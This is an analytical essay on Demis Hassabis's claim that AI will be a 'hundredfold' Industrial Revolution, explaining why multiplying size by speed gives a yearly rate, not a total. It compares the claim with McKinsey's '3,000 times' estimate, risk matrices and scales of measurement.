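# Is AI a hundredfold Industrial Revolution? What multiplying the size of a transformation by its speed measures

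## Who says AI will be a hundred times the Industrial Revolution?

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010, expects AI to have "10 times the impact the Industrial Revolution had, but 10 times faster as well". He said this in July 2025 on the computer scientist Lex Fridman's podcast, and multiplied the two figures to get "a 100X, the impact and the speed combined" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He has repeated the two figures many times since, usually without multiplying them.

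DeepMind now belongs to Google. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, and he ran the laboratory until August 2026. He then became the chair of DeepMind and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as he and Pichai announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The forecast therefore comes from someone who knows the technology about as well as anyone but works for a company that sells it.

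The Industrial Revolution was the shift to mechanised production that began in Britain in the later 18th century. Historians dispute when it ended, and Hassabis uses a round figure of a hundred years for its length. He compares it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people define differently. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he uses it to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. He says nobody has built one yet. In the October 2026 profile that Mint carried as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier that year, he had said three to five.

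Economists often measure a change like the Industrial Revolution by GDP per person, the value of what an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year, and the doubling time is the number of years output takes to double at that rate. Output that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and at 7% a year it doubles in about 10. Hassabis has not said that he means GDP by "impact", and he names no measure in the statements that follow.

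### The claim, version by version

Hassabis repeated the hundredfold claim on 22 May 2026, when he spoke at Stanford's business school with Jonathan Levin, the university's president. In the transcript that McDowell (2026) published on 18 June, he again puts the impact at ten times the Industrial Revolution's and the pace at ten times faster, "a decade instead of a century". He multiplies the two to get "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", which he says is "probably an underestimate". Later in the conversation he uses only one factor of ten, saying "it's 10 times the Industrial Revolution".

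On other occasions he has given the two tens and left them unmultiplied:

- In August 2025 he told The Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". Crouse (2025) quoted the interview in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*.
- On 19 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Business Today (2026) quoted him as expecting "something like 10 times the impact", arriving at ten times the speed. He glossed the speed as a decade rather than a century there too, as reported in The New Indian Express' *World approaching a 'Threshold Moment' in AI with Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026).
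- In April 2026, on the 20VC podcast, the phrase was "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". The Decoder reported it in *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*.
- On 14 July 2026 he published his *Framework* essay, where the impact is "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed".

The essay is the only one of these that he wrote rather than spoke, and the figure of a hundred does not appear in it. That may mean nothing, but if he thought of the hundred as the finding and the tens as its inputs, he would probably have included it.

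Most of the wordings include a hedge ("probably", "maybe", "something like", "perhaps"), and Hassabis tends to introduce the comparison as something he "sometimes" says. He is more specific about the speed than the size, usually explaining that a process that took a century will take a decade. But none of the quoted wordings gives the decade a starting year. If AGI arrived in 2029, for example, a decade counted from the Stanford talk would end in 2036, and one counted from AGI would end in 2039. Anyone checking the forecast against economic data needs to know which starting point he means.

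### What happened to it in the retelling

Most of the press reports cited here give both of Hassabis's figures, ten times the size and ten times the speed. Crouse's headline gives only the size, and the speed appears in the first paragraph. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) gives only the speed. Its student reporters wrote that the technology itself is advancing about ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, whereas Hassabis was talking about how quickly its effects would unfold. The Decoder's headline, which describes ten industrial revolutions in a single decade, is the closest to what he said.

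The figure of a hundred has been reported less accurately. On the day the July essay came out, the Chinese finance site 金融界, in *诺奖得主哈萨比斯称AGI影响为工业革命10倍，200余专家联名警告缓冲期仅几年* (2026), reported both tens correctly but then said they add up to an era of upheaval at "100 times speed". The essay doesn't contain that figure. A notice at the end of the article says that an AI system generated the text. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution", quoted on its own from the Stanford talk, doesn't mention speed, and most people would take it to mean a hundred times the impact.

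These are different forecasts, and he makes neither. A change with a hundred times the impact would be ten times larger than the one he describes. If the change came a hundred times faster, his century would fit into one year instead of the ten he forecasts.

### What Hassabis uses the figure for

Both times Hassabis multiplied the size of the change by its speed, he was answering a question about other people's worries. Fridman had asked how concerned programmers should be for their jobs. Hassabis replied that new jobs would appear, as they did with the internet, but that society would find this change harder to deal with because of its size and pace. He urged leading economists and philosophers to start thinking about it, and suggested a "universal basic provision" that would share out the gains in productivity, perhaps as services.

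At Stanford, Levin asked about surveys in which Americans express negative views of AI. Hassabis said the public was right to be concerned and gave the hundredfold figure as one reason. He added that the figure was "probably enough for us to try and comprehend and deal with", which suggests he meant it to convey a scale. A calculated estimate would normally come with a range, or at least a method. In the same answer he criticized other leaders in the industry for being "way too certain" and said there was huge uncertainty about what would happen. That is hard to reconcile with a hundredfold change that is probably an underestimate, unless he meant the figure loosely.

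Answering a student later in the session, Hassabis said he is always a little astounded by how sceptical economists are when he talks to them. They ask where AI is showing up in GDP, and he replies that it will be ten times the Industrial Revolution and asks them to start planning. This is a weak argument, because it answers a request for evidence by repeating the forecast. But the economists' question does not refute him either. He is predicting the effects of a system that does not exist yet, and those effects could hardly be in the national accounts already. He wants economists to start planning because he thinks a world without scarcity will need a new kind of economic system and, as he told Levin, "we don't have long to prepare".

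According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis acknowledged that he intended some of his urgent wording to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. The article does not link that admission to the hundredfold figure. He is at least as likely to have meant his line about "the foothills of the singularity", which drew far more attention in May 2026. Still, the hundredfold figure serves the same purpose with the same audiences.

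The essay of July 2026 uses the two tens more optimistically, to introduce a list of benefits that includes faster drug discovery, clean energy and new materials. Its warnings come later, in an argument for regulation. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the proposed standards body, which would be modelled on the private watchdog that polices Wall Street. The new body would test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their release and could coordinate a slowdown if the dangers mounted. The same multiple of the Industrial Revolution has been used both to promise abundance and to justify alarm, and the number itself doesn't indicate whether the change would be good or bad.

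### The economists' version, without numbers

On 13 July 2026, the day before the essay, a group of economists made a similar-sounding comparison in a statement. The organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia (on leave at the AI company Anthropic) and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, had signed the statement when it was released, according to the announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Two days later, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

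The text is four sentences long, as ABC News noted in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy, larger than the Industrial Revolution", but over "a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They also call for research on the economics of such a change and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

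The only number here is the ten years, which refers to the growth of AI's power. The signatories give no figure for the size or speed of the economic transformation, and they don't multiply the two. They also write "may" and "could" throughout, so the text commits them to very little. A hypothetical economist who expected AI to bring one and a half times the gains of the Industrial Revolution, spread over thirty years, could honestly sign it, and so could someone who believed everything in the Stanford talk.

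That looseness is probably why so many people signed. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) makes this point and lists signatories as far apart as Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed while arguing that the pursuit of AGI is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work, a view far from Hassabis's golden age. The University of Virginia's business school, UVA Darden (2026), describes the text as one contribution to an unsettled debate about the "pace, scale and consequences" of the change. Hassabis puts a factor of ten on both pace and scale.

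The organisers and signatories acknowledged this in their own comments. Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate at New York University, said the size and timing of AI's effects were highly uncertain. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog. Korinek made the strongest claim about speed, saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". He made that remark in the press release, and the other signatories did not sign it.

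John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, publicly objected that it was absurd for policymakers to act before they have any idea what they are doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. He did not object to the comparison, and he granted that AI might have big effects. The dispute that followed was about whether to intervene. Nobody argued over a multiple, because nobody had proposed one.

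These economists say that AI could bring a bigger and much faster change than the Industrial Revolution, but they don't endorse the hundredfold figure or either of the tens behind it. Among the statements here, only Hassabis's gives those numbers. The timing makes it easy to confuse his claim with theirs. The article in 金融界 puts his "ten times" and the warning from 200 experts in one headline, and it changes the economists' "could" to "will".

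### What the hundred might be a hundred of

Consultants at McKinsey multiplied speed by size in this way before Hassabis did, and arrived at 3,000 times the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis's figure could mean any of three things.

The hundred could mean that AI would change the world a hundred times as much in total as the Industrial Revolution did. The phrase "a hundred X of the Industrial Revolution" sounds like this on its own, but this reading contradicts the previous sentence, in which the impact is ten times as large.

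The hundredfold figure could be a rate: ten times as much change in a tenth of the time means a hundred times as much change in an average year of the AI transition as in an average year of the Industrial Revolution. One could at least compute this, given a way to measure the change.

The figure could also be a loose score, with no unit, for how big and sudden the change will feel. The phrase "the impact and the speed combined" fits this reading best. A speaker can use such a score to urge an audience to worry more or start planning sooner, but an economist could not check statistics afterwards and find that it had been 40 or 300.

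## What does multiplying size by speed calculate?

Multiplying the size of a change by its speed gives the average amount of change per year. By Hassabis's figures of ten times the size and ten times the speed, that yearly average would be a hundred times that of the Industrial Revolution, but the total change would be only ten times as large.

To see why, let M be the size of the Industrial Revolution, on any measure one likes, and let T be its duration. Its average rate of change is M/T. Hassabis expects a change of size 10M in a time of T/10, so the new average rate is:

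10M ÷ (T/10) = 100 × M/T

Suppose the Industrial Revolution brought 100 units of change in 100 years, or 1 unit a year. The AI transition would then bring 1,000 units in ten years, or 100 units a year. That is a hundred times as much change per year, but only ten times as much in total, so "a hundred times" is correct only if "per year" is added.

### Energy and power

Physicists avoid this confusion by measuring energy in joules and power in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. A device that uses 100 joules over 100 seconds has an average power of 1 watt, and one that uses 1,000 joules over 10 seconds has an average power of 100 watts. The second device has a hundred times the power but uses only ten times as much energy.

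The gap between the two quantities can be enormous when the time is very short. In 2025 a laser called ZEUS fired at 2 petawatts (2 quadrillion watts), more than 100 times the world's electricity output, according to the University of Michigan's *The US has a new most powerful laser* (2025). The pulse lasted 25 quadrillionths of a second. Multiplying power by time gives an energy of about 50 joules, which a 10-watt light bulb uses in five seconds. The Debrief's *World’s Most Powerful Laser, ‘ZEUS,’ Equips U.S. With Beam* nevertheless said the experiment had "an energy total" above 100 times global output. Taking "a hundred X" to mean a hundred times the impact is the same mistake.

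A process with a higher rate can have a smaller total. Laser Focus World's *Livermore Petawatt laser sets new pulsed-power record* (1996) reported that an older laser at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California delivered about 580 joules in 490 quadrillionths of a second, reaching 1.25 petawatts. ZEUS has more power, but the Livermore pulse carried more than eleven times as much energy. The order of historical transformations could similarly change depending on whether one ranks them by pace or by size.

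### Two meanings of "ten times faster"

In the calculation above, "ten times faster" means "in a tenth of the time", but people more often use the phrase to describe a rate. A car that goes ten times faster covers ten times the distance in an hour, so if it also has ten times as far to go, the trip takes the same amount of time.

If Hassabis meant speed as the amount of change per year, AI would bring ten times as much change per year as the Industrial Revolution did. A transformation ten times the size would then still take a century. Multiplying its speed by its size would count the size twice, because the speed is ten times higher only because the transformation is ten times larger.

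Hassabis rules this out when he adds that the change will take a decade rather than a century, but he doesn't always add it. Someone who hears only the two factors of ten could reasonably expect the transition to last until the 2120s or later.

### Other changes that score a hundred

Many different changes have the same average rate. For illustration, the table sets the size of the Industrial Revolution at 1 and its duration at a round 100 years.

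| Change | Size | Duration | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1 | 100 years | 1 |
| Hassabis's forecast for AI | 10 | 10 years | 100 |
| A hundred times the size, at the old pace of a century | 100 | 100 years | 100 |
| The same size in a single year | 1 | 1 year | 100 |
| A tenth of the size, very suddenly | 0.1 | about 5 weeks | 100 |
| A thousand times the size, very slowly | 1,000 | 1,000 years | 100 |

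The last change in the table is ten thousand times as large as the one above it. A government would prepare for the two changes in very different ways, if it could prepare for the five-week one at all. Knowing that both score 100 wouldn't help it prepare for either. Hassabis's two tens are more useful than their product, because the product alone doesn't show which two numbers were multiplied.

A brief shock can score higher than Hassabis's AI transition. The Resolution Foundation's *Record-busting collapse in GDP as output in April falls by a fifth* (2020) reports an initial official estimate that UK GDP fell 20.4% in April 2020, during the first Covid lockdown. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled output in 100 years, an average gain of 1% of the starting level per year. A change of 20.4% in one month is a rate of about 245% per year, or 245 times the Industrial Revolution's rate.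 So if we ignore the minus sign, April 2020 scores about 245, compared with 100 for Hassabis's AI transition.

One could fairly object that April 2020 was not a transformation because the change was temporary, whereas the Industrial Revolution lasted. The statistics office, the ONS, noted that many retailers had stopped trading only temporarily. One could also object that output fell. But multiplying size by speed doesn't account for whether a change lasts or whether output rises, so someone has to decide what counts as a transformation before calculating its score.

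### The average and the peak

The average rate of a transformation may be close to the actual rate in only a few years. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, describe a robust finding that changes between energy systems follow an S-curve. They start slowly, speed up, and level off as the new technology approaches its final share.

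If the AI transition followed a curve of this kind, its yearly rate would vary a great deal. As an illustration, take a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution that goes from 1% complete to 99% complete in ten years, along the standard symmetrical S-curve (the logistic function). Compare each year with the average year of an Industrial Revolution that went from 1% to 99% in a century:

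- In the first year, AI would bring about 15 times as much change.
- In the year around the midpoint, it would bring about 230 times as much.
- Over the whole decade, the average would be 100 times as much.

The hundredfold figure applies to the completed decade, or to a comparison of the two curves at matching stages, such as peak against peak. A multiple of 15 in the first year therefore wouldn't be grounds for rejecting Hassabis's forecast, and a multiple of 230 at the midpoint wouldn't show that he had been too cautious.

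The choice of start and end points matters nearly as much. Grubler and colleagues explain that on a logistic curve, a transition that takes 10 years to go from 10% to 90% takes about 20 years to go from 1% to 99%. Suppose Hassabis's decade covers the middle 80% of the AI transition, while his century covers nearly all of the Industrial Revolution. The middle 80% of the Industrial Revolution then took only about 50 years, and the like-for-like multiple drops from 100 to about 50. Grubler and colleagues similarly criticized the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool for measuring transitions only up to a 25% market share, when the historical studies measured them up to 50%. They argued that this halved the durations.

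Their example of catalytic converters, the devices that clean car exhaust, is more striking. After US regulators required them, all new cars had one in less than a year. But old cars stayed on the road, so it took 10 years for converters to reach 80% of all cars and 20 years to reach 98%. Either one year or twenty could reasonably be given as the length of this transition, so any score that divides by duration could differ by a factor of twenty even if everyone agreed on the size.

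### When "ten times bigger" is a quantity

The derivation allowed M to be "on any measure one likes", but some measures don't support multiplication. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out which ones do, after a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years failing to agree on whether anyone could measure human sensation. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, distinguishes four kinds of scale:

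- **Nominal:** the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.
- **Ordinal:** the numbers give an order, as in the hardness scale for minerals, but the steps may be unequal.
- **Interval:** the steps are equal but the zero is a convention, as with Celsius temperatures and calendar dates.
- **Ratio:** the steps are equal and there is a true zero, as with length and weight.

"Ten times as much" means something only on a ratio scale, where ratios stay the same when the units change. If one length is twice another in metres, it is also twice as long in feet. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

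Duration meets this standard. Stevens points out that one period of time can be twice as long as another, although one calendar date cannot be twice another. "A tenth of the time" is therefore a proper quantity once someone has fixed when each transformation starts and ends. Some measures of size also meet the standard, such as the extra goods and services an economy produces in a year, but a tenfold gain could still mean two different things, depending on whether one counts absolute amounts or proportional rises. Dividing the size by the duration gives what Stevens calls a derived magnitude, a legitimate kind of quantity that includes density.

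Our impressions of how big a change is have no equal units and no true zero. Nobody can say whether the step from the telegraph to the telephone was as large as the step from the telephone to the internet. Zero impact might mean that the world stays as it was, or that it keeps changing at its old pace. Suppose the Industrial Revolution brought 100 units of change in a century and AI brings 1,000 in a decade. If the world would have changed by half a unit a year anyway, that trend accounts for 50 of the Industrial Revolution's units and 5 of AI's. Subtracting it leaves 50 and 995, so AI's impact is about twenty times as large instead of ten, and multiplying by its tenfold speed gives about two hundred instead of a hundred.

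Stevens was still willing to use impressions. He thought that he and a colleague had built a ratio scale for loudness by asking listeners to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. Panels of historians could perhaps judge the impact of inventions in the same way, but their answers might not be consistent enough to form a scale, and Hassabis doesn't refer to any such exercise. One member of the British committee held that a law about the intensity of sensations was meaningless until somebody explained what it meant to add them. The same objection applies to "ten Industrial Revolutions", because it isn't obvious what it would mean to add a second one to the first.

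### What goes wrong in risk matrices

Safety engineers often multiply scores that are really ranks. They use a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for how often something goes wrong with one for how much damage it does. Some matrices only assign a colour to each combination, but others multiply the two ratings. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance appears to multiply them, according to Wolters Kluwer.

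Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example with two leaking vehicles. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which multiply to 6. The plane gets 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, which multiply to 4. The scores rank the car as the worse polluter, although it leaks 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. (Krisper puts the car at about 100 litres, an arithmetic slip. The correct figure makes the example stronger.) Raising the plane's frequency rating to 2 would put it ahead by only 8 to 6, although it leaks nearly eight times as much as the car.

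The fault lies in the ratings. Multiplying 0.5 litres by 52 leaks a year gives the right answer for the car, and Krisper accepts that multiplying impact by probability works when both are on ratio scales. But only the order counts on an ordinal scale, so the rating of 4 for "more than 10 litres" could equally have been 10 or 50. If it were 10, the plane would score 10 and beat the car. Since changing the labels without changing their order can reverse the ranking, the ranking doesn't show which leaks more oil.

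The risk analyst Tony Cox is the best-known critic of these tables. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the weekly spill as the higher risk, although the hourly spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

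Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind this. If you plot impact against probability, all the risks with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve, xy = n. The cells of a risk matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so they can't follow the curve. Some points in a "high" cell will therefore have a smaller product than some points in the "medium" cell beside it. The same applies to size and speed. The five changes that score 100 in the earlier table all lie on one such curve, but someone who sorted them into "big" or "small" and "fast" or "slow" would be unlikely to notice that their scores are equal.

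Cox found that matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the common hazards tend to be mild and the severe ones rare. A matrix can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions. Something like this correlation holds between the size and speed of technological change. Grubler and colleagues report that the energy technologies which spread furthest also took longest to do so. They give a similar comparison for transport. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, while building up the whole transport system took about 80 years in each. (These are the times from 10% to 90%.)

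This is a reason to distrust a score made from two impressions, though it doesn't prove that people rank historical transformations worse than chance, since Cox's result concerns a particular kind of table. Larger changes were slower in the history of power plants, railways and cars, so Hassabis's forecast of a change ten times the size of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time is more unusual than the multiplication suggests. AI may turn out to be an exception to this pattern, but it would have to be a very large one for the forecast to be right.

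### The best case for the hundred

Hassabis can still defend the figure as a statement about pace, which is what he uses it to warn about. People adjust to a change a few years at a time, so the yearly rate may matter more to them than the total, which nobody can calculate until the change is over.

Asking how much change happens within a given period can make this defence more exact. Suppose both transformations begin at the start of the period, proceed at a steady pace, and bring no further change once complete.

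| Period | Industrial Revolution | AI transition | AI as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.05 | 5 | 100 |
| 10 years | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 years | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
| 40 years | 0.4 | 10 | 25 |
| 100 years | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The hundredfold figure is right for a government with a five-year term. A person who starts work at the beginning of the transition and retires after 40 years would see 25 times as much change as someone who did the same during the Industrial Revolution. Over a century or longer, the multiple is ten.

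An oil leak continues, so its yearly rate is a good guide to the total over any period. The plane that loses 200 litres a year will lose 2,000 litres in ten years. The AI transition, however, would run at its hundredfold rate for ten years and then stop, because the whole change would be complete. The hundredfold figure would be of little use to a historian looking back from 2200, but a minister of education planning the next five school years would have good reason to care about it.

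The defence works only if Hassabis chooses a measure on which AI is ten times as large and means "per year" when he says a hundred. His claim would then be that, for ten years, AI will bring a hundred times as much change per year as the Industrial Revolution did, which someone could eventually check. The arithmetic cannot settle whether a hundred times the pace would do a hundred times the harm.

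## What did McKinsey's "3,000 times the Industrial Revolution" measure?

Ten years before Hassabis multiplied ten by ten, three directors of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, made a similar calculation. In *No Ordinary Disruption* (2015), Richard Dobbs, James Manyika and Jonathan Woetzel described four forces that they thought were remaking the world economy. They estimated that this change was ten times as fast as the Industrial Revolution and 300 times as large in scale, and multiplied the two to get "roughly 3,000 times the impact". The estimate appears in an excerpt from the book, McKinsey's *The four global forces breaking all the trends*.

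Unlike Hassabis, Dobbs and his co-authors had a measure in mind, and most of their calculation can be reconstructed. They multiplied the number of people whose incomes were rising by how fast those incomes rose. Their 3,000 is therefore better defined than Hassabis's hundred, but "impact" is the wrong word for it, and it has very little to do with technology.

### The table behind the number

The speed comes from comparing how long countries took to double their GDP per person as they industrialised. A slide in McKinsey's *Industrial Internet of Things Impact and Adoption* pairs these times with each country's population at the start. The first two columns of figures below are from the slide, and the last two are calculated from them as an illustration.

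| Country | Years to double GDP per person | Population at the start (millions) | Millions of people ÷ years | Multiple of the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 154 | 9 | 0.058 | 1 |
| United States | 53 | 10 | 0.19 | 3 |
| Germany | 65 | 28 | 0.43 | 7 |
| Japan | 33 | 48 | 1.5 | 25 |
| South Korea | 10 | 22 | 2.2 | 38 |
| India | 16 | 822 | 51 | 880 |
| China | 12 | 1,023 | 85 | 1,460 |

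The division gives the number of person-doublings per year, where one person-doubling is a doubling of one average person's income. Britain had about 58,000 a year and China had about 85 million. China's multiple of 1,460 combines a pace 13 times Britain's with a population 114 times as large. South Korea doubled its income even faster than China did, but its multiple is only 38 because it had 22 million people.

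All the figures behind the 3,000, including the doubling times, were in circulation before the book came out. In October 2012 Rediff (2012) quoted a speaker who gave doubling times of 150 years for Britain, more than 50 for the United States, 12 for China and 16 for India. He put the population at about ten million for each of the early industrialisers and roughly a billion each for China and India.

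### How 200 became 300

China and India together began with 1,845 million people, 205 times Britain's 9 million. McKinsey Quarterly's *Mobilizing for a resource revolution*, an article about demand for food, energy and metals, makes the same comparison, stating that the two countries were doubling their incomes at about ten times England's pace and "around 200 times the scale".

The headline on the slide is "10x faster at 300x prior scale", but the Asian countries' total population is only 213 times Britain's, even with Japan and South Korea included.

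Dobbs explained the larger figure in IBTimes UK's *McKinsey* when the book came out. He said the Industrial Revolution had "involved 10 million people", while the changes in emerging markets "involve three billion people", which is 300 times as many. The three billion is probably a forecast of how many people would join the global middle class over the following two decades, which appears in both the resources article and the book. McKinsey Quarterly forecast that this class would grow from 1.8 billion to nearly 5 billion.

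If so, the division compares people expected to cross an income line with the whole population of industrializing Britain, from mill owners to farm labourers. Many of the people expected to cross that line live outside China and India, although the factor of ten for speed describes only those two countries.

The mismatch is small for a comparison this rough. Adding the table's scores for China and India gives about 2,340, so the published 3,000 is about 30% higher than the evidence on the slide supports.

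The British baseline matters much more. The United Kingdom already had 21 million people in 1820, according to historical estimates on the blog Northern Economist, so the 9 million must date from much earlier, probably around 1700. The 154 years would then have begun more than half a century before British manufacturers mechanised anything on a large scale, and those slow decades make Britain's pace look slower than it was during the Industrial Revolution. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, puts British growth per person at about 1.02% a year by 1850, which doubles income in about 68 years. China was about six times as fast as that, instead of 13 times. Using the United Kingdom's 1820 population as well lowers China's score from 1,460 to about 280.

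### What a person-doubling gets right

Even with an uncertain baseline, this calculation is better than multiplying "impact" by speed. Every country in the table has the same income gain, one doubling, so nobody has to judge whether China's industrialisation was a "bigger" change than Britain's. Size is measured only by population, which governments count. A critic can substitute other dates or census figures and recalculate, as in the previous paragraph.

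The scores can also be added. India's 51 million person-doublings a year and China's 85 million make 136 million. If China had been a hundred separate countries, their scores would still add up to 85 million.

The measure treats all doublings as equal, so a family that goes from $2 to $4 a day counts as much as one that goes from $50 to $100. Not everyone would accept that, but it seems reasonable for comparing poor countries with the poor Britain of the past.

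The 3,000 is a yearly rate, for the same reason that Hassabis's hundred is, but McKinsey mislabeled it "impact". When three billion people double their incomes once, the total is 300 times what it was when ten million did. An IBTimes UK headline called the changes "3,000 times bigger than Industrial Revolution", which is ten times too high if each person's income doubles once.

Dobbs did give enough information to work out a different total for the whole transition. He told the same outlet that the world was "10 years into a 30-year transition". At McKinsey's figure of ten times Britain's pace, incomes double about every 15 years, or almost twice in thirty years. Three billion people would then accumulate nearly 6 billion person-doublings, about 600 times the 10 million from Britain's single doubling.

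The population factor is also useless for judging how disruptive the change feels. On McKinsey's figures, a factory worker in Shenzhen saw incomes rise 13 times as fast as a Lancashire weaver did. The billion other people going through the same change did not make it 1,460 times as fast for anyone. Hassabis's hundred has no explicit population factor, so it measures a different quantity from the 3,000, and comparing the two doesn't show that he is being modest.

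### What the sum leaves out

The book's four forces are the rise of cities in emerging markets, faster technological change, ageing populations, and growing flows of trade, money, people and data. McKinsey attributes the 3,000 figure to all four. But the table covers income growth in industrialising countries, which falls mostly under the first force. Technology and trade count only to the extent that they helped those countries grow, and ageing doesn't appear.

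Ageing would probably have lowered the number. Dobbs and his colleagues noted that China's labour force peaked in 2012 and that the European Commission expected Germany's population to shrink by a fifth by 2060. They thought smaller workforces would leave growth more dependent on productivity. Ageing is a large social change that would slow the doubling of incomes, so it would raise a measure of total disruption but lower a measure of economic growth.

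Technology would have raised the number by an amount that depends on the example. In an interview printed with a longer extract from the book, AESC's *The Four Global Forces Breaking All the Trends*, Dobbs said that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people and Twitter took nine months. That is about 50 times as fast, and multiplying it by the same 300 would give 15,000 Industrial Revolutions, a figure no less valid than 3,000 as a measure of "disruption". The authors also wrote that the four forces amplify one another, like waves. They may be right, but multiplying the speed of a single process by its scale doesn't capture this.

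### What happened after 2015

The pace in the table requires GDP per person to grow by about 5.9% a year in China and 4.4% in India. Both countries came close between 2015 and 2023. On official figures, GDP per person rose by roughly half in China and two-fifths in India, rates that would double it in about 13 and 16 years respectively. This period includes the pandemic, when India's economy shrank sharply. Many economists suspect that China's official figures are too high, so its true doubling time may be longer.

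India was also keeping up with China when compared at the same stage of reform. In 2016, its 26th year of economic reform, India had a GDP per person of $5,961 at 2011 prices, according to Ideas for India's *Has China really outperformed India*. China had reached $5,122 at the same stage of its own reforms, which began 13 years earlier. This suggests that much of the gap between them today comes from China's head start, though it doesn't show that India grew faster, because the two countries started from different incomes.

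The book's more specific forecasts were riskier. The authors expected the GDP of Tianjin, a port city near Beijing, to grow from about $130 billion in 2010 to around $625 billion in 2025, close to Sweden's. That required growth of 11% a year for fifteen years. Tianjin's official GDP for 2024 was about 1.8 trillion yuan, or roughly $250 billion, so its output would have had to more than double in a year to meet the forecast. The authors seem to have assumed that one of China's fastest-growing cities would keep growing at close to its boom-time rate.

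The speed is harder to check for the rest of the three billion people, because the authors didn't list their countries. But the general outlook for poorer countries has worsened. In August 2026 the World Bank announced its annual development report under the title *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*. Few people would have used the phrase "an Era of Weak Growth" in 2015. Dobbs's timetable has the transition running until about 2035, so it is too early for a final judgment. So far, the speed in his table has held for the two countries it was taken from, but there is less reason to think it holds for the other billion or so people needed to reach the factor of 300.

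### How a century fits into ten years

The table does show that later countries can repeat a known transformation much faster. The first doubling of income took Britain 154 years, Germany and the United States between 50 and 65, Japan 33, and South Korea ten. Hassabis's "decade instead of a century" therefore has a precedent, at least for a single doubling.

South Korea could grow so fast because its firms could buy machines and copy methods that other people had slowly developed. In Britain, inventors had to come up with the steam engine and the spinning machine, and mill owners had to work out how to run a factory. Economists call South Korea's kind of growth "catch-up growth", and person-doublings don't distinguish it from growth that comes from new inventions.

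Much of the gain in China came from people moving from the countryside to cities. EconDash's *US GDP per capita vs China India* estimates that about 350 million people did so between 1990 and 2020, and that urban workers produced three to five times as much as rural ones. Export factories created more than 100 million formal jobs.

Suppose, for example, that everyone works on farms, and one worker in three then moves to a city job that produces four times as much. Average output doubles, although nobody has invented anything and no farm or factory has become more efficient. If the other two-thirds follow, it doubles again. Everyone is then in the city, so this source of growth has run out. A country that grows this way can double its income in 12 years, but it can do so only about twice.

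The table also leaves out how long each country waited for its growth to begin, because McKinsey starts counting only then. For most of the world, that was very late. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). China's 12-year doubling came well over a century after Britain's had finished. Industrialisation has been spreading around the world for more than two centuries and still hasn't finished.

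This makes the Asian precedents more useful for some forecasts about AI than for others. The World Bank now says that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close the gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions. Hassabis uses the same two lengths of time, but the Bank is describing countries that would adopt a technology others had built, much as South Korea did. It also finds that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies of comparable importance. South Korea's experience is decent evidence that this kind of rapid catch-up is possible, though many countries had access to the same machines and didn't grow nearly as fast.

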